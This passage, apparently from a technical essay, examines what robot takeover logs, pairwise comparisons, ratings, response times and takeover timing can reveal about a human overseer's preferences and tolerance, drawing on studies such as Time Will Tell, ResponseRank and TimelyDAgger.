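Takeovers don't show how the overseer ranks the three accepted passes, but an engineer can ask the overseer which of two passes they prefer. The engineer needs at most three such questions to rank the accepted passes, and one more to rank the two rejected ones.

If overseers make no errors, their answers reveal only how they rank the passes, so the original, scaled and stretched overseers answer identically. Baldassi, Maccheroni and colleagues (2023) prove in *Algorithmic Decision Processes* that such comparisons determine values only up to a strictly increasing transformation. The comparisons don't reveal the tolerance either, because the overseer never has to decide whether either pass is good enough.

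Random errors make the answers more informative, as long as the errors follow a known pattern. In the model of Baldassi and colleagues, someone who shows no bias towards either option chooses i over j with probability

exp(v(i)) / [exp(v(i)) + exp(v(j))],

and the frequencies determine the values v up to an added constant. If the original corridor values are in these units, the overseer prefers 100 cm to 80 cm 73% of the time and 60 cm to 40 cm 95% of the time, which gives gaps of 1 and 3. Takeovers then place the bar between −2 and −5. If the overseer compares every pass with the 100 cm one, their tolerance must lie between 2 and 5.

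The same model allows for a bias towards the status quo by multiplying the probability of switching from j to i by a factor s, which is below 1 if the person is reluctant to switch. Suppose s is 0.5, and an overseer accepts an 80 cm pass in place of a planned 60 cm one 37% of the time and the reverse swap 13% of the time. The ratio of these rates gives the gap in value, which is 1, and their sum gives s. Takeovers provide only one of these two rates, because the robot's action is always the status quo. From the 37% alone, we couldn't tell this overseer from one who has no reluctance to switch but slightly prefers the 60 cm pass.

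### Finding the boundary with fewer questions

Comparisons can also make finding the boundary much quicker. When actions differ in more than one respect, a learner that gets only yes-or-no answers about single actions may have to ask about every action, as in the earlier example of 100 passes arranged in a circle. Kane, Lovett and colleagues (2017), in *Active classification with comparison queries*, study a learner that can also ask which of two examples is farther on the accepted side. With n examples that differ in two features, such as room and delay, and a straight-line boundary, the number of questions this learner needs grows with log n instead of n.

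Their method starts by picking 30 passes at random and asking whether the overseer would take over from each. Comparisons then identify the accepted pass closest to the boundary. A rubber band stretched around all the accepted passes has a corner at this pass. Moving from the corner along either side of the band never brings us closer to the boundary, and combining these moves lets us reach every point inside the angle between the two sides. The overseer must therefore accept every untested pass inside that angle, however far it is from the corner. The same procedure works for the rejected passes.

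Each round takes at most 60 questions and has at least an even chance of settling half of the remaining passes. For a million possible passes, the method needs at most about 2,400 questions on average, but without comparisons it could need a million.

A third feature, such as speed, can eliminate the saving. Kane and colleagues construct n points in three dimensions for which every method needs a number of questions proportional to n. They arrange the points so that an overseer who accepts them all and an overseer who rejects just one, whichever one it is, would put them in the same order. The learner can't tell these overseers apart by asking for comparisons, so it has to ask about the points one by one.

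The saving returns if either of two conditions holds. The first is that each example takes only a limited number of bits to describe. A robot with 20 on-off settings has about a million possible behaviours, but the number of questions is only around 20², or 400, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Many real robots should meet this condition, since they record distances and times to limited precision. The second condition is that no example lies too close to the boundary. The margin can be very small, because the number of questions grows only logarithmically as the margin shrinks, though that number also grows with the number of features.

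These results assume that overseers never make a mistake. The comparisons must also depend on the same quantity as the takeovers, an action's value minus the bar. Within one situation, the engineer can just ask which pass is better. To compare a pass in a corridor with one in a doorway, where the bars may differ, the engineer would have to ask which came closer to making the overseer take over. Even then, the method only finds the boundary sooner, and the tolerance and the value scale remain unknown.

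### Ratings

A five-point rating seems to measure how good an action is, but it only places the action between cut points that the overseer chose and the engineer can't see. Suppose the original overseer gives a 5 to passes worth more than −0.5, a 4 down to −1.5, a 3 down to −4, a 2 down to −7, and a 1 to anything worse. The scaled overseer's cut points are ten times as large, and the stretched overseer's are −1, −2.85, −3 and −500. All three give the same ratings:

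| Passing distance | Rating | Original value | Scaled value | Stretched value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 cm | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 80 cm | 4 | −1 | −10 | −2.8 |
| 60 cm | 3 | −2 | −20 | −2.9 |
| 40 cm | 2 | −5 | −50 | −3.1 |
| 20 cm | 1 | −9 | −90 | −1000 |

These ratings rank all five passes, which takeovers could not do. But the equal steps from 5 to 1 correspond to very unequal gaps in value, so averaging ratings can be misleading. The risky robot from earlier, which passes at 20 cm once in 100 times and otherwise at 100 cm, would average 4.96. The steady robot, which always passes at 60 cm, would average 3. An engineer who trusted the averages would choose the risky robot for everyone, including the stretched overseer, who strongly prefers the steady one.

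Economists have the same difficulty with surveys of happiness. *Time is Knowledge* (Benkert, Liu and Netzer, 2024) plots the answers of 3,743 people against income and finds that the share who call themselves "rather happy" rises more slowly at higher incomes. Extra money may add less happiness for people who already have plenty, or happiness may keep rising steadily while people's reports of it level off.

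Tying each point on the scale to a known amount would help. An engineer could define a 3 as a pass the overseer would wait 10 to 20 seconds to avoid, and a 2 as one they would wait 20 to 40 seconds to avoid. Each rating would then place a pass within a known range of seconds. This is close to making overseers wait whenever they take over, except that they only have to imagine the wait, which may make their answers less reliable.

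### Response times

People usually take longer to choose between two options they value almost equally. A common explanation is that they collect noisy evidence about the options until it favours one of them by a large enough margin. When one option is much better, the evidence reaches that margin quickly, but when they are nearly equal, it fluctuates and takes longer to get there. In the simplest version of this model, if an exactly even choice takes 3 seconds on average, a choice in which the person picks the better option 88% of the time takes an average of 2.3 seconds. Tripling the difference in value between the options reduces that average to 1 second.

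*Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018) uses this pattern to solve a problem with choice frequencies, from which we can infer nothing about average preferences unless we assume something about the errors. In the paper's example, a person chooses between a certain payment of 1 and a one-in-twenty chance of 20, and their appetite for risk varies from one occasion to the next. They take the certain payment 60% of the time, yet on average they value the gamble slightly more, because they strongly prefer it on the occasions when they choose it. Someone who assumed balanced errors would get this person's average preference backwards.

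Their criterion uses the share p of choices that favour x over y, the fraction F(x,t) of the choices of x that the person makes by time t, and the corresponding fraction F(y,t) for y. If

pF(x,t) ≥ (1 − p)F(y,t) for every t,

the person values x at least as much as y on average. In other words, if we count the choices made so far, x must never be behind. A person could choose y less often and still value it more on average only if they sometimes preferred it very strongly. Those choices would be fast, so y would be ahead early on.

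Suppose an overseer compares the 80 cm pass with the 60 cm pass 100 times and chooses 80 cm 60 times. If 25 of the choices of 80 cm and 10 of the choices of 60 cm come within the first second, and 80 cm stays ahead from then on, the overseer values 80 cm at least as much as 60 cm. If the first-second counts are instead 5 and 15, the criterion isn't met, and the choices don't show which pass the overseer values more. The proof assumes that larger differences in value always produce faster choices, and that speed depends on the difference in the same way for both options. Benkert and colleagues note that the criterion settles slightly more than 60% of the choices in one existing data set.

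If the errors are balanced, response times also show which gaps in value between options are larger. When the overseer chooses the better option with probability p, the relevant response time is the one by which they have made a fraction (1 − p)/p of their choices of that option, not the mean or median. This fraction is a quarter when p is 80% and two-thirds when p is 60%. A shorter time means a larger gap. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues use this to rank options that a person has never compared directly.

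Response times would also distinguish the original corridor overseer from the stretched one. The gap between 60 and 40 cm is larger than the gap between 100 and 80 cm for the original overseer, but smaller for the stretched overseer. Their response times would therefore differ, provided speed depends on the gap in the same way for every pair. The scaled overseer could still produce the same times as the original, because we don't know how large a gap any particular time represents.

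Benkert and colleagues generalise these results to all yes-or-no decisions. If we knew exactly how the speed of an answer depends on the strength of feeling behind it, we could recover the whole distribution of that strength. If we know only that stronger feelings give faster answers, we can recover only facts that stay true however the scale is stretched.

Benkert and colleagues tested the approach on an experiment in which about 600 people said whether they would get vaccinated. Among people given an appointment by default, 30.3% declined, compared with 34.2% of people whose default was no appointment. Using response times, the researchers predicted that 33.8% would decline with no default, and 33.5% did. Averaging the two groups would have given 32.3%. Some of this accuracy must be luck, because with around 200 people in each group, every percentage is uncertain by about 3 points. When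 the researchers resampled the data 5,000 times, their method came closest of the three they compared in 57% of the samples.

Supervision has a default too, since the robot carries on unless the overseer acts. An engineer could compare this arrangement with one where the robot waits for approval, and time the overseer's responses in both. If the method worked as well for supervision, it would show how much of an overseer's apparent tolerance comes from the default.

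### ResponseRank

Kaufmann, Metz and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, tried to learn strength of preference from response times on a larger scale. Because the same response time can mean different things for different people, their method ranks comparisons by speed only within a similar group, such as one person's answers. It then trains a value model to predict larger gaps in value between the options when the answer was faster. In simulations, it needed 61 to 83% as much data to match a standard method that uses only the choices.

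The result did not carry over to real response times. In a collection of human judgments about chatbot answers, with 227 participants and four judgments per comparison, response times did not help, possibly because people also had to justify their choices and answer other questions before submitting. Using the degree of agreement among the four judges instead improved the model's score on a separate test by 3.0 percentage points, and matched the standard method's score with about 30% fewer comparisons. Asking people whether their preference was slight or clear gained only 0.6 points, which could easily be due to chance.

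An engineer could measure how much overseers agree by showing several of them the same recording and counting how many would take over. But overseers may disagree because the decision is close or because their tolerances differ, so this method works best when they have similar standards.

### Does the timing of a takeover count as a response time?

A takeover happens at a particular time, but it lacks most of what these methods require. The criterion of Alós-Ferrer and colleagues requires response times for both answers, but an overseer who doesn't take over has no response time. It is also unclear when to start timing, and the situation changes while the overseer is deciding.

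Suppose an overseer objects as soon as the gap between a robot and a pedestrian falls below 50 cm, and takes half a second to react. If the robot closes the gap at 20 cm per second, the overseer takes over at 40 cm. At 40 cm per second, the overseer takes over at 30 cm. The second takeover comes sooner and at a smaller gap, but the overseer's standard is the same. An engineer who varied the speed could plot the takeover gap against it and extend the line back to zero speed to recover the 50 cm boundary. This method would fail if the overseer anticipated the danger or wanted more room from a faster robot, as people apparently do.

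Takeover timing is still useful for some purposes. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* tests whether a robot arm can infer a person's goal better if it considers when they corrected it, as well as how. Timing improved guesses based on the start of the correction, but did little to help identify the goal precisely. The researchers also report from their earlier work that people tend to step in sooner when a robot seems more competent, so an early takeover need not mean the overseer is strict.

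To get usable response times, an engineer could pause the robot, show the overseer what it is about to do, and ask them to approve or reject it. Approvals and rejections would then both be timed from the same starting point. Some people also respond faster than others in general, which the engineer could correct for by timing their answers to an unrelated question. It is harder to correct for some choices being more difficult than others. As Benkert and colleagues point out, people choose quickly between a trip to Paris and the same trip plus a dollar because the choice is simple, not because they care much about the dollar. An overseer may likewise immediately choose an 81 cm pass over an 80 cm one but hardly mind which they get.

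### Learning when to ask for help

The first moments of a takeover can show whether it came at the right time. *TimelyDAgger* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses them to improve a robot that asks for help. The robot measures how far its internal processing departs from the patterns it showed on successful demonstrations, and hands control to an expert when the departure exceeds a threshold.

After each handover, the robot looks for two cues. If the expert begins by undoing the robot's last movement, the request probably came too late. If the expert does just what the robot would have done, it probably came too early. When both cues are present, the first takes priority. The robot then changes its threshold γ:

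new γ = old γ × exp(−βy),

where y is 1 to ask earlier, −1 to ask later and 0 for no change. With β = 0.1, each cue moves the threshold by about 10%.

Timing had a large effect on what the robot learned. In a drawer-opening task, the researchers tested six fixed handover times, using the same amount of expert data for each. Success after training rose from 42% when the expert took control immediately to 78% when the expert waited until step 80. The full method had the highest success rate in 13 of 15 combinations of task and robot model. A program acted as the expert in these simulations, and in the competing method that imitated human-gated supervision, it took over only after a predefined failure. That method's weaker results therefore don't show that people are bad at choosing when to take over.

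The threshold in TimelyDAgger is the robot's own and applies to unusual internal activity, not to value, so changing it doesn't measure anyone's tolerance. But the cues could help with ordinary takeover logs, where it is hard to tell which action provoked the overseer. If the overseer begins by undoing the last two seconds of movement, they probably objected to something the robot did then. If they continue just as the robot would have, the latest action was probably not the problem.

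### Choosing what to ask

Jeon and colleagues simulated how an engineer might choose which kind of feedback to ask for next. The options were demonstrations, in which a person shows the best route, and comparisons between two routes. Their robot moved around grids of 25 by 25 coloured squares, and the reward depended on three unknown weights, one for each colour component. The robot started with a large set of possible weights and discarded those that conflicted with each answer. It always chose the question that would leave the smallest expected set. The researchers repeated this for 50 different true rewards, with 10 questions each, and tested the results on four new grids.

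Demonstrations were the most informative at first, and comparisons were later. A demonstration is informative because it shows that one route is at least as good as every other. But once all the remaining candidates agree on the best route in each grid, another demonstration adds no information, while a comparison between two inferior routes can still separate them. The robot that could use both learned as quickly as one using only demonstrations and as precisely as one using only comparisons.

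The simulated people made no mistakes, which probably favours demonstrations, since real demonstrations can be clumsy. The robot also scored demonstrations by the average number of candidates they would leave but comparisons by the worst case, which puts comparisons at a disadvantage. It assumed that both took the same effort, although showing a route usually takes longer than choosing between two. With human overseers, comparisons might therefore become the better choice sooner than they did here.

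For an engineer who starts with a takeover log, the best question is likewise one that the remaining candidate overseers would answer differently. A comparison would distinguish the original overseer from one who likes 60 cm best, but distinguishing the original from the scaled overseer would require a known price.

| Feedback | Value order | Value differences | Tolerance | Reference action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
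| Takeovers alone | Accepted actions above rejected ones | No | No | No |
| Corrections | Corrected action above the robot's, if the correction is good | In units of effort, if we know how effort costs grow | No | A rough candidate |
| Comparisons without errors | Complete | No | No | Only if it is the best action |
| Comparisons with a known error pattern | Complete | In units of noise | A range, with takeovers and a known reference action | Only if it is the best action |
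| Ratings | Complete, except for ties | Only if the cut points are known | No | No |
| Timed comparisons | Often, without assuming balanced errors | Which gaps are larger, if errors are balanced | No | Only if it is the best action |
| Takeover timing | Little beyond the takeover itself | No | No | No |
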